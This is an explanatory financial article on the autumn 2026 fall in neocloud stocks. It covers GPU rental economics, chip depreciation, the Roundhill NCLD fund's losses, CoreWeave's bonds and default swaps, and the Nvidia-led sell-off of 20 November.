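# The Collapse of Neocloud Stocks in Autumn 2026

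## What neoclouds are and how a rented chip pays for itself

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), usually on Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, and neoclouds buy them largely with borrowed money. Neocloud shares fell steeply in October and November 2026. On 30 November the portfolio manager Larry Berman (2026), in *AI correction not likely over until there is no cloud*, noted that the sector's only exchange-traded fund had lost about half its value in a few months, and he suggested that the wider fall in AI stocks would probably not end until the neoclouds' troubles did. His column mixes several explanations that require different evidence. The shares may have been overpriced. Lenders may have lost confidence in an industry where suppliers help to fund their own customers.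 Or the supply of computing power may be catching up with demand, which would squeeze the companies that rent it out. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how a neocloud earns its money and how long that takes.

### What a neocloud sells

The customer pays to use GPUs in a working data centre, along with electricity, cooling and networking. In the largest deals the customer often takes "bare metal", meaning the machines without the provider's software, because an AI laboratory has engineers who can handle the software themselves.

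According to Roundhill Investments' page for its *NCLD Neocloud ETF* (2026), traditional clouds offer storage, databases, software and networking as well as computing, and sell much of it at variable, on-demand prices, while neoclouds tend to sign customers up for several years. The largest traditional clouds, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, are called hyperscalers.

Big technology companies compete with neoclouds and also rent from them. Mazza and DiFazio (2026), in *On Neocloud Nine*, list a $21 billion contract between Meta and CoreWeave, the leading neocloud, and another between Meta and Nebius worth up to $27 billion. Microsoft has a $9.7 billion contract with IREN, a former bitcoin miner. These companies could build for themselves, and do, but data centres with spare power had become very hard to find. Mazza and DiFazio cite figures from the property firm CBRE that put vacancy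 in four main US markets at 1.3% in early 2026, down from 5.8% in 2023. (They wrote for Roundhill the day before it launched its fund, so they had something to sell. The vacancy figures are CBRE's.)

Neoclouds rent out chips for anything from an hour to five years or more, and their customers and pricing vary with the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), divides the market into three parts. Short-term rental covers hourly use and contracts of less than three months. Providers rarely change their posted prices for these rentals, so a change in demand first shows up in the number of idle chips. Smaller AI companies sign contracts of three months to about three years, and prices for these contracts react fastest when supply tightens. AI laboratories sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough to power tens of thousands of chips.

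The megawatt is the industry's usual unit because power, more than floor space, limits what a site can hold. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses company filings and presentations to compare what a megawatt earns in a year under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave gave a price of about $40 million for three-to-six-month contracts signed in the third quarter of 2026. IREN reported more than $20 million on its recent three-year contracts. Under five-year contracts, Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million, but Nvidia, which rents from IREN for its own research, pays $18.2 million to $18.7 million.

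A longer commitment generally comes with a lower price, but the comparison is rough. The contracts date from different months and cover different chips, and CoreWeave does not disclose whether it counts all the power a site draws or only the power that reaches the computers. A contract's stated term is also misleading if a party can leave early, which would matter a great deal to a lender. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google under contracts that run to 2029, but after an initial period either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Microsoft's standard purchase terms let it cancel without cause, but its agreement with IREN excludes that clause.

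Cape Fear Advisors cite an HSBC estimate that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million a year from the same megawatt, more than neoclouds do, because they sell on shorter contracts to many small customers and offer a general-purpose cloud around the chips. A neocloud with one five-year customer gives up that extra income in return for a long contract it can show a bank when it wants to borrow.

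### From contract to repayment

The IREN and Microsoft deal has enough published numbers to follow the money through.

When Microsoft signed a contract to pay IREN $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts of computing, the sum went into IREN's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. A neocloud's backlog can far exceed what it is able to deliver. Across eight operators, Mazza and DiFazio count roughly 12,280 megawatts under contract and about 1,800 in operation.

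Next, the customer makes a prepayment before it receives any capacity. Microsoft's was about a third of the cost of the GPUs. IREN's more recent customers have paid 45% to 55%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A prepayment works like an interest-free loan from the customer, which the neocloud settles later by delivering computing, after it has already spent the money.

The neocloud then borrows against the contract. Asset-backed debt gives the lender a claim on particular chips, buildings or customer contracts, so if the neocloud fails, the lender can take those assets or collect the customer's payments. The customer's credit matters at least as much as the neocloud's. IREN arranged $3.6 billion against the Microsoft contract at a little over 7% a year including fees. It arranged $2.4 billion at 9% for contracts with customers that lack an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give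 to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Some AI laboratories with weak credit have a hyperscaler sign the contract and pass the computing on to them for a fee, an arrangement SemiAnalysis describes as common.

When Nvidia proposed a very large financing plan in the autumn, banks and investors valued its chips, and the infrastructure around them, at less than Nvidia did, Reuters reported in *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). A lower valuation means a smaller loan against the same chips, so the neocloud has to raise the rest of the money elsewhere.

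IREN ordered $5.8 billion of servers from Dell. This is capital spending, which means spending on chips, buildings and power equipment that last for years. The prepayment and the loan cover about $5.5 billion of the order if both go entirely to the servers. The data centre costs another $14 million to $16 million a megawatt, or roughly $3 billion, and IREN has to raise most of that elsewhere. It can issue new shares or take on parent-level unsecured debt, which the top company borrows without pledging any assets. Holders of that debt rank behind the secured lenders for repayment.

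At full capacity, Microsoft's contract brings in $1.94 billion of revenue a year, though IREN receives less than that in cash because of the prepayment. Repaying $3.6 billion at 7.1% in equal yearly amounts over five years would take about $880 million a year. The remaining cash has to cover electricity, staff, the building and whatever the parent company owes. Rent starts only once the chips are running, so if construction is delayed, interest builds up before any rent comes in.

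SemiAnalysis makes a good case for this arrangement. A loan that ends with the contract removes most of the risk that rents will fall before the neocloud has paid off its debt. This protects the secured loan, but it does much less for shareholders and unsecured lenders, who paid for the parts of the project that no contract covers.

### Shares, bonds and default swaps

A share is a slice of a company's ownership, and its holder gets what remains after the company has paid everyone else. Debt magnifies changes in the share price. Suppose a business is worth $100 million and owes $70 million, so its shares are worth $30 million. If the value of the business falls by 15%, the shares lose half their value. A 50% fall in the share price can therefore reflect a much smaller fall in what investors think the whole business is worth.

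An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of investments, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Roundhill's neocloud fund (ticker NCLD) began trading on 6 August 2026 and charges 0.65% a year.

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. It pays fixed interest and returns its face value on a set date. Berman's example was a CoreWeave bond that pays 9.625% a year and falls due in July 2032. CoreWeave sold it at face value in June, and by the end of November it traded at 75 cents on the dollar. Someone who buys at that price still collects the full interest, and gets a dollar back in 2032 for every 75 cents paid. The yield, which rises as the price falls, is the buyer's annual return if CoreWeave makes every payment. At 75 cents it is somewhat more than 16%. CoreWeave still pays the same interest on its existing bonds, but the yield gives a fair idea of the rate investors would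 want on a new one.

Lenders can also buy credit default swaps, paying a yearly fee to a seller who covers their loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. In mid-October the fee for CoreWeave was around 1,000 basis points, as Reuters reported in *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $1 million a year. Reuters equated that with a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. That estimate depends on a guess about how much lenders would recover after a default, and the fee includes compensation for the seller's risk, so the real odds may well be lower.

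### What one chip has to earn

A neocloud that borrows the whole price of a chip and repays it in equal yearly amounts has to pay, each year,

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where C is the installed cost, r is the borrowing rate and n is the number of years the chip brings in rent. This is the formula for an ordinary mortgage. Dividing by the hours rented in a year gives the part of the hourly price that goes on paying for the chip. A chip that customers rent 80% of the time works for 7,008 hours a year.

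IREN's order allows a better estimate of a chip's installed cost than the round figure of $50,000. The order's $5.8 billion of servers for 200 megawatts comes to $29 million per megawatt. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts runs about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 480 per megawatt. Each chip, with its share of the server around it, would then cost about $60,400. This assumes IREN packs its chips as densely as SemiAnalysis supposes, so the estimate could be off by a few thousand dollars.

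| Borrowing rate | Years of rent | Hourly charge at $50,000 | Hourly charge at $60,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6 | $1.59 | $1.92 |
| 9% | 5 | $1.83 | $2.22 |
| 9% | 4 | $2.20 | $2.66 |
| 9% | 3 | $2.82 | $3.40 |
| 15% | 5 | $2.13 | $2.57 |

Raising the interest rate from 9% to 15%, a very large jump for any borrower, adds 35 cents an hour to the cost of the more expensive chip. Cutting its working life from five years to three adds $1.18. Once a neocloud has financed a chip, the number of years it earns rent therefore matters much more than the interest rate. But higher rates can stop a company from building capacity it has already promised to a customer, and they make floating-rate loans more expensive. The Information asked in *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* how exposed those loans were after the Federal Reserve raised rates and investors began to expect another increase.

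The chip is also only part of the cost. At $15 million a megawatt, each chip's share of the data centre is about $31,000, which adds 55 cents an hour when spread over an assumed 15 years at 9%. IREN's sites draw 1.6 megawatts for each megawatt that reaches the computers, so each chip accounts for about 3.3 kilowatts, or 20 cents an hour if electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and insurance add perhaps another 20 cents, which is a guess. The full cost is then about $3.17 an hour if the chip is bought with a five-year loan at 9%.

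Microsoft reserves its chips around the clock, so its contract is easier to judge by the year. It pays IREN about $20,200 per chip per year. At IREN's borrowing rate of 7.1%, the same assumptions give costs of a little under $22,000 per chip per year. Microsoft's prepayment closes some of the gap, because IREN pays no interest on that money. Still, on these figures the contract only roughly covers its costs, and most of IREN's profit would have to come from what the chips and the building earn after the fifth year. Cape Fear Advisors reach a similar result by spreading the cost of building a megawatt over five years. That comes to between $8.6 million and $11.4 million a year, compared with the $9.7 million per megawatt that Microsoft pays. SemiAnalysis estimates higher returns, with most long contracts earning a percentage in the teens each year. Different assumptions about the price of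 power or the value of a used chip could easily explain the gap between these estimates.

IREN's three-year contracts, by contrast, pay more than $20 million a megawatt. That is nearly $42,000 per chip each year, against yearly costs of about $31,000 even if the chips are worth nothing when the contract ends. IREN can make money on those terms whatever a GB300 rents for in 2030, as long as its customers survive for three years. These are the customers without investment-grade ratings.

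### Rental prices in 2026

Rents rose for most of the year. The SemiAnalysis index of one-year contracts for the H100, a previous-generation Nvidia chip, went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis builds the index from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks it against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. The firm therefore has unusually good information, but also a stake in a busy market.

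Short-term prices swung more sharply. On the Ornn Compute Price Index, the hourly price of the newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later (Tunguz, 2026), with jumps around the release of major AI models. The gap between the B200 and the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 over the same weeks, which implies that the H200 also rose, from about $2.03 to $3.15. A neocloud with costs similar to those in the example would have lost money on hourly B200 rentals in early March and made a large profit by late April, so banks would not want loan repayments to depend on hourly prices.

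Prices rose for two reasons. Demand grew quickly, above all from AI agents that write software. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A shortage of memory chips also made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed or dropped their plans and the chips already in place became more valuable. Prices kept climbing into the summer, and CoreWeave told investors of an increase of about 25% across its GPU types in July.

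On 30 November The Information reported, in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, that a sudden excess of supply had appeared in recent weeks, with servers unsold and rents falling. It is hard to blame the whole collapse on this, since CoreWeave's shares and bonds were already falling hard in mid-October, though investors may have seen it coming. They had long been doubtful. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their recent range even as rents rose sharply.

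Changes in rental prices take time to affect a neocloud's financial results. A company with five-year contracts gained little from the spring's prices and loses little when prices drop, as long as its customers keep paying. Price changes affect it when contracts end or when it opens new capacity without a buyer. Companies with many short contracts are affected within months.

Silicon Data's daily rental indices for the main Nvidia chips, including the A100, H100 and B200, should show how far the slide goes. The company also publishes the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which follows what AI companies charge for the text their models process, counted in small units called tokens. Berman ended his column with a chart of token costs and read the falling price as good news for demand, but added that it might put pressure on GPU providers' margins. Both could happen, because cheaper tokens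 attract more use but bring the seller less revenue from each hour of computing.

### How long a chip stays useful

The result in the example depends on how many years a chip can earn rental income, and people in the industry have argued about that since well before the shares fell.

Companies spread the cost of a machine over its expected life through a yearly charge called depreciation, so a longer expected life means a smaller charge each year. CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. On a $60,400 chip, CoreWeave's method takes about $10,100 a year off profit and Nebius's takes $15,100, though the cash spent is the same. Comparing the two companies' profits without adjusting for this makes CoreWeave look better than it should.

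Critics think even five years is too long to write off a GPU. DSHR's Blog (2025), whose author worked at Nvidia in its first years, compares GPUs with the machines that mine bitcoin. Miners wrote those machines off over five years, but by one estimate the machines stayed profitable for only 16 months because more efficient models kept arriving. The slow write-off made the miners' profits look better than they were. Much more money is at stake in AI. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning in the Economist that the big technology companies could lose $2 trillion to $4 trillion of market value if servers lasted only one or two years.

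The bitcoin comparison is imperfect because GPUs can do many jobs, some of which suit older chips, while a mining machine does only one and competes directly with every newer machine that does it. SiliconANGLE (2025) made this argument against the charge that cloud companies were "cooking the books". Amazon lengthened its depreciation schedule for servers from three years to four in 2020 after it found that older machines still earned money from less demanding work. By late 2025, the three largest cloud companies all used six-year schedules.

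Rents in 2026 favoured the longer estimates. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, some for four more years. CoreWeave renewed contracts for some of its A100s, which are a generation older, for three years on terms it would normally expect from a one-year deal. *The Shape of Compute Curve* (MBI Deep Dives, 2026) quotes a podcast in which Stephen Balaban of the neocloud Lambda said that the company was still using GPUs it had fully written off, and that the critics had been "completely wrong".

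Balaban sells what he was praising, but the renewals are real contracts and strong evidence against the gloomiest forecasts. A chip that was worthless after two years would not have found a customer for years four to seven. But the renewals don't show how old chips will fare once new ones are easy to get, because they all happened during a shortage. MBI Deep Dives makes this objection and attributes the strength of old chips to coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, without which rents in 2026 would have been much lower. It doubts that even the companies selling computing power know whether anything comparable will appear in the next few years. It also cites data showing that identical GPUs lost value at rates that differed by 30% to 45% depending on the customer, which would mean that no single figure for a chip's life can be right for a whole fleet.

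John Arnold, a former energy trader who sits on Meta's board, has called computing power "backwardated", a commodity-market term for goods that cost more for immediate delivery than for later delivery. The contract prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected show a similar pattern, with higher rates for contracts lasting months than for those lasting years. Part of the difference is a discount for commitment, but it is also consistent with buyers and sellers expecting computing to get cheaper.

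Neoclouds would still rent out their old chips if computing became cheaper. Once a neocloud owns a chip and has a building to put it in, it gains by renting the chip out at any price above the 40 cents or so an hour it spends on electricity, staff and repairs, unless it could use the same power for something newer. A GPU can therefore stay rented for eight years and never earn the $2.22 an hour that its five-year loan required.

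## The Roundhill Neocloud ETF: what fell by half, and when

Berman's 50% figure comes from a small, new fund dominated by two companies. When Roundhill's NCLD began trading on 6 August 2026, Nebius made up 30.83% of it and CoreWeave 27.30%, followed by IREN at 7.72%, according to Roundhill Investments' launch release (2026). The largest of the other 13 holdings were former bitcoin miners and data-centre landlords, such as Hut 8, TeraWulf and Applied Digital.

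Roundhill actively manages NCLD rather than tracking an index, though it expects to change the holdings only about once a quarter. A company qualifies if neocloud work accounts for at least half of its revenue, backlog or committed capital spending. A miner that still earns most of its money from bitcoin can therefore qualify through its committed spending. Roundhill also counts cooling, networking and power equipment as neocloud work, so the fund can hold companies that don't rent out chips.

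US tax rules effectively stop a fund like this from keeping more than a quarter of its assets in one company's shares. Roundhill stays within the rules by using total return swaps, contracts in which a bank, for a fee, pays the fund any gain on a share and collects any loss from the fund. About two thirds of the fund's exposure to each of its two biggest companies came through swaps on 12 August, based on the holdings listed in Robinhood's *Roundhill Neocloud ETF* (2026).

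The fund's swaps do not seem to have magnified its losses. Swaps can do this, as borrowing can, because a fund doesn't have to pay for the shares up front. But in Roundhill Investments' factsheet, *NCLD Roundhill Neocloud ETF* (2026), the launch holdings add up to almost exactly 100% of the fund's assets, and by mid-August it held about a quarter of its money in Treasury bills. The swaps replaced shares the fund would otherwise have bought.

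Roundhill advertised NCLD as the first neocloud ETF, and Berman still counted only one on 30 November. The other fund he discussed, BAI, covers AI companies in general. He wrote that NCLD "tracks" the sector, which is loose wording because the fund has no index. An index usually has a calculated history that starts years before any fund based on it, but NCLD has only its own prices, which start in August.

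Berman dates the high in AI stocks to June 2026 and thinks it may stand for many years. NCLD cannot measure the fall from that peak because the fund didn't exist until two months later. CoreWeave's shares had once traded above $125, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Falls to a One-Year Low as AI Infrastructure Sells Off* (2026), but had already dropped to about $81 by early September, before the autumn. Nvidia peaked later than June, setting its record on 6 October, the same day as the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange.

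### Did it really lose half?

Berman said the fund was down about 50% "in the past few months" but gave no starting date. The fund's price moved so much in its first weeks that the choice of starting date significantly changes the calculated decline.

On launch day, Roundhill's page showed $1 million of assets and 40,000 shares, or $25 a share. Within seven trading days the fund had traded as low as $21.80 and as high as $28.10. It closed at $23.43 on 27 August, according to Stock Analysis' *Roundhill Neocloud ETF (NCLD)* (2026). It then fell to $9.54 before recovering to about $12.88 on 1 December, the day after Berman's column, and $13.07 on 2 December. Trackinsight's *Roundhill Neocloud ETF* (2026) is the source for the $9.54 and $13.07 prices.

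| Starting point | Price | Loss at the low of $9.54 | Loss on 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August high | $28.10 | 66% | 53% |
| Launch value | $25.00 | 62% | 48% |
| Close on 6 October | $24.36 | 61% | 46% |
| Close on 27 August | $23.43 | 59% | 44% |
| August low | $21.80 | 56% | 40% |

Berman's figure is a fair approximation, though investors who bought at the August high had lost more. Trackinsight reports a smaller loss since launch, 41.5%. That implies a starting price of about $22.30, so the fund probably lost around a tenth of its value on its first day or soon after, before the August rally.

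Many of the fund's investors avoided the full loss. At the end of August the fund had 2.54 million shares and about $55 million of assets. By 2 December it had €79 million, although each share was worth 44% less. Investors must have bought heavily as the price fell, and more than half of the fund's shares in December had been created since August. Many owners had paid $17 or $14 a share, and a few who bought near the bottom had large gains.

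### More than two bad companies

Nebius and CoreWeave together made up 58.13% of the fund, but a halving of both stocks could not alone explain its 48% loss since launch. If both had halved and the other holdings had not moved, the fund would have lost about 29%. For the loss to reach 48%, the other holdings would also have had to fall by about 45% on average.

Share prices support this. Investing.com's *Roundhill Neocloud ETF (NCLD)* (2026) listed the fund's main holdings in early September and again in mid-November. Between those dates IREN fell 54%, Nebius 43%, CoreWeave 34% and Hut 8 29%, while the fund itself fell 38%. IREN fell more than either of the two giants, and on 20 November it closed at $11.82, 70% below its early September price.

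Investors sold all of these companies, even though they have different customers and different debts, and some of them mainly rent out buildings. The companies may have had a problem in common, such as the cost of borrowing, or many people may have bought the whole group as a single bet on AI and were now selling. The fund's price doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### August to October

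The fund launched just before a rally. Less than a week later, *CoreWeave & Nebius Are Soaring* (Terzo, 2026) described some of the most extreme one-day gains of the AI building boom. The fund rose 29% above its first low before the rally faded. By early September the price had fallen as low as $20.91, a quarter below the August high, and the decline in neoclouds could already have looked like a separate event. But the fund recovered through September and closed at $24.36 on 6 October.

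The worst stretch began the next day. The fund lost 32% in the eight trading days after 6 October, according to daily closes in YCharts' *Roundhill Neocloud ETF (NCLD)* (2026). It fell 12% on 14 October and 11% on the 16th, as investors also dumped CoreWeave's bonds. Daily trading in the fund rose from fewer than 400,000 shares on 6 October to 3.4 million on the 19th.

The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, is a useful comparison because it includes many technology companies but doesn't depend on neoclouds. It peaked at 31,361 in October and closed at 27,065 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026).

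| Date | NCLD | NCLD since 6 October | Nasdaq 100 since its October peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | $16.55 | −32% | n/a |
| 30 October | $15.23 | −37% | about −10% |
| 11 November | $15.95 | −35% | −10% |
| Late-November low (NCLD); 20 November (Nasdaq 100) | $9.54 | −61% | about −20% |
| 2 December (NCLD); 30 November (Nasdaq 100) | $13.07 | −46% | −14% |

The neoclouds fell between three and four times as far as the index. Their debts probably explain part of the gap. About four fifths of the fund's net loss between 6 October and 2 December had happened by 30 October. Nvidia's loss of its chief executive and the rout of 20 November made the biggest headlines, but both came after most of the damage. An explanation of the collapse therefore has to account first for October, when the trouble was clearest in the debt market.

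NCLD fell 35% between the closes of 1 and 30 October, apparently without any borrowing of its own. The VARA fund reportedly lost 33% in October. An investor who had put everything into neocloud shares without borrowing would have done about as badly, so the size of VARA's loss doesn't show whether it had borrowed.

The fund rallied even in October, gaining 16% in the two days to the 28th, but it lost all of that gain by the 30th. It rose almost 10% on 3 November and lost 9% the next day.

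### The political scare of 5 November

On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. NCLD traded at $12.20 that afternoon, down 13% on the day and half its price a month earlier.

Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* (2026) attributes the start of the selling to fears that Democratic leaders in Washington and in states such as Texas and Ohio would slow the building of data centres. Delays could ruin a neocloud that has signed contracts for far more capacity than it has built, because it still needs permits and power. But a neocloud whose data centres are already running would face less competition and could charge more. Berman thought that some limits on growth would probably help to balance supply and demand. Investors sold both kinds of company, which suggests they cared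 more about the growth they had already paid for than about next year's rents.

The other explanation was that prices were too high. David Bahnsen, an investment manager quoted by Kiplinger, said technology valuations had become "completely disconnected from reality". The day's falls fit that view quite well. Shares in the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk, which had tripled and quadrupled during the year, lost 17.5% and 22.3%. But AppLovin, which runs an AI advertising platform, rose 31% after good results, so investors were still willing to pay high prices for AI companies that could show profits.

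The fund then rebounded again, and by 11 November it was back at $15.95 after gaining 14.4% in one day, according to Investing.com's technical page for the fund.

### Huang's resignation

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its founder, had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Nvidia's shares dropped as much as 14% at the open and finished 4.3% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

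Neoclouds had particular reason to worry about Huang's departure, because a new chief executive might be less willing to fund customers' growth. Under Huang, Nvidia, their main chip supplier, had also become a major investor in companies that build AI data centres, as The Brussels Times' *New York stock markets slip following Nvidia CEO's departure* (2026) notes.

Yet the market was calm at first, and the Nasdaq 100 lost only 0.3%. trend.at's *Nvidia-Aktie fällt um 4 % nach Rücktritt von Huang* (2026) reports that investors moved money out of Nvidia and into other large chip companies. AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5%, which suggests that the buyers did not expect AI spending to collapse. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Xinhua, saw no drop in demand for chips and expected customers to switch suppliers if Nvidia lost its lead.

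The resignation's effect on neoclouds is hard to isolate because Nebius fell 16.8% the same day, after publishing its quarterly results. At Nebius's launch weight in the fund, that drop alone would have taken about 5% off NCLD. But NCLD fell 15%, from $15.95 on 11 November to $13.61 a few days later, so something else also pushed it down, and the resignation may have been part of it.

It probably did more harm over the following week. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter. Its shares rose in after-hours trading, then kept falling. The board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, while Huang offered to return if the board thought it best for shareholders. By the morning of 20 November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026)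 had linked the wider fall in AI shares to doubts about whether AI spending could continue while Nvidia looked for a permanent chief executive.

### What happened on 20 November

The Nasdaq 100 closed down 5.61% that Friday, according to *英伟达暴泻14%* (楚楚, 2026), a market report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A price ticker on 24/7 Wall St.'s website instead showed a fall of 4.63%. Late in the session the index was 20% below its October high, according to *纳斯达克100指数尾盘跌幅扩大至6%* (2026), from the financial site 东方财富网.

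The most obvious trigger was a Reuters report that enforcement staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, were examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. The timing fits, as EconoTimes reported Nvidia down only 3.7% shortly after 11 a.m. in New York. By 3:15 p.m. the fall had reached 12%, according to *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (Phillips, 2026), and the shares closed 14% lower. That left them 47.5% below their 6 October level, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

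Reuters did not say which accounting the SEC was looking at, when the inquiry had started or whether the SEC would take any action. Nothing in its report supports a link between the inquiry and Nvidia's financing of neoclouds. Nvidia's shares were already falling that day when the news came out, and the news made the decline much worse.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone public the day before in a record share sale that some investors had hoped would restore confidence. The shares cost $83 in the offering and closed the first day at $97.17, but that Friday they fell to within five cents of the offering price before ending at $88.91. 凤凰网's *英伟达暴跌14%* (2026) lists several pressures that built on one another, rather than a single cause. Investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, expected higher interest rates, and had crowded into the same trades, which they closed all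 at once.

Interest rates are the weakest explanation on that list, at least for this one day. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that Friday from 5.05% to below 5% as investors sought safety, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), and traders became slightly less sure of a rate increase in December. Rates may well have been pushing the shares down for weeks before that. There is better evidence for the rush to close positions. Gold normally gains when people are frightened, but it fell by more than 4%, and a metals trader told Yicai that some investors had sold it to raise cash after their losses in shares.

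On 20 November, CoreWeave lost 12% and traded below its March 2025 IPO price of $40. IREN lost 18%, and Applied Digital and Cipher Digital lost between 16% and 19%. AMD, Micron and Broadcom also fell between 12% and 14%. In October the neoclouds had fallen much further than the technology market, but this time they fell roughly in line with the rest of AI hardware, or a little worse. That day's losses alone give little reason to think neoclouds were the source of the sell-off.

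### The rebound

NCLD probably hit its low of $9.54 that day or very soon afterwards, since its lowest price was still $11.49 in mid-November. The Nasdaq 100 gained more than 6% on Monday 23 November and another 1.27% on 30 November, but still ended the month down more than 4%.

By 2 December NCLD had climbed 37% from its low. This recovered less than half of its earlier 61% fall, because the gain was on a much smaller base. The fund would have needed to rise another 86% to reach its 6 October close.

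Berman thought the recovery in AI shares was a bounce after excessive selling rather than the start of a new rise. He thought another increase in interest rates could set off the next fall, and the Federal Reserve was due to decide on rates at its meeting on 8 and 9 December. The hyperscalers, Nvidia and the neoclouds would not start reporting results again until late January.

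## CoreWeave's bonds and default swaps in October

CoreWeave's October troubles centred on two unsecured bonds, which rank behind its secured loans. In April 2026 it sold $2.75 billion of notes paying 9.75% a year and due in October 2031. In June it sold $1.25 billion of 9.625% notes due in July 2032, which Berman later used as his example. By 20 October both bonds traded more than a fifth below face value.

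Lenders had seemed relaxed in June. That month Applied Digital, which builds data centres and leases them out, raised $1.59 billion for a CoreWeave site at 7%, down from a comparable rate of 10% in November 2025 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Applied Digital was the borrower, but its lenders were relying on CoreWeave's rent.

### The week of 12 October

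Insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 881 basis points a year on Monday 12 October, up from 547 at the end of June, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds fell on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the 2031 notes traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%. Its shares fell 15.5% that Wednesday, their worst day since February.

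On Thursday CoreWeave's shares fell another 6% before the market opened, and the yield on its 2031 notes briefly passed 16%, which Reuters described as above the level that usually signals distress. Reuters put the cost of default insurance at around 1,000 basis points, while Axios put it near 1,100 the same day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reported that the shares had lost more than 25% in five trading days by Friday's close.

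These yields were very high even for a risky company. Junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade, yielded 8.41% on average that Wednesday, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The rating agency S&P places CoreWeave in its B category, one step above the CCC category for very weak borrowers, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that the company's bonds were "trading more like triple-C".

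He was not far off. CoreWeave's 15% yield was roughly 10 percentage points above the ten-year US government yield. To hold CCC debt that week, investors wanted about 12.7 points more than government bonds paid, compared with 3.2 points more for junk bonds as a whole. The gap for CCC debt had been 9 points in early May, so lenders had grown warier of weak companies in general, including many with no connection to AI.

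### Possible triggers

In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, an Axios article, Phillips and Peck (2026) wrote that the immediate cause of Wednesday's selling was "tough to pinpoint", but tentatively suggested interest rates. Data published that morning showed that US consumer prices had risen faster in September than economists expected, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) briefly jumped above 5.30%. The Federal Reserve had raised its main rate in September for the first time since 2023, and investors expected another increase before the end of the year.

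Higher Treasury yields reduce the price of existing bonds from a company like CoreWeave, because the fixed interest on those bonds becomes less attractive. They also raise the company's cost of new borrowing.

The timing fits this explanation poorly, though. CoreWeave's bonds started falling on Tuesday, before the inflation figure came out. The ten-year yield rose on Wednesday morning but was back to about 5.19% by the afternoon, and the rise had reversed by the end of the day, apparently because worried investors were moving money from AI into government debt. CoreWeave's bonds still fell further on Thursday.

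Default swaps help separate the two effects because their fee covers the risk of default, not the general level of interest rates. The June bond yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave issued it and about 15% in the week of the rout, a rise of about 5.3 percentage points. The swap fee rose by 4.5 to 5.5 points over roughly the same months. Fear of default can therefore account for most of the increase in the bond's yield, and the direct effect of Treasury yields was probably small. Higher rates could still have added to that fear, since CoreWeave had to keep borrowing to build what it had promised.

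Several investors were worried about refinancing. David Royal, the investment chief at Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many companies were borrowing for fairly short periods, "but you can't refinance it at 15%". A company that borrows for five years to buy assets it hopes to use for longer has to refinance at whatever rate lenders demand when the loan falls due. Lenders also had a lot of AI debt to absorb. The Economist estimated that AI companies and their suppliers, including power utilities, had taken on almost $850 billion of debt since the start of the year.

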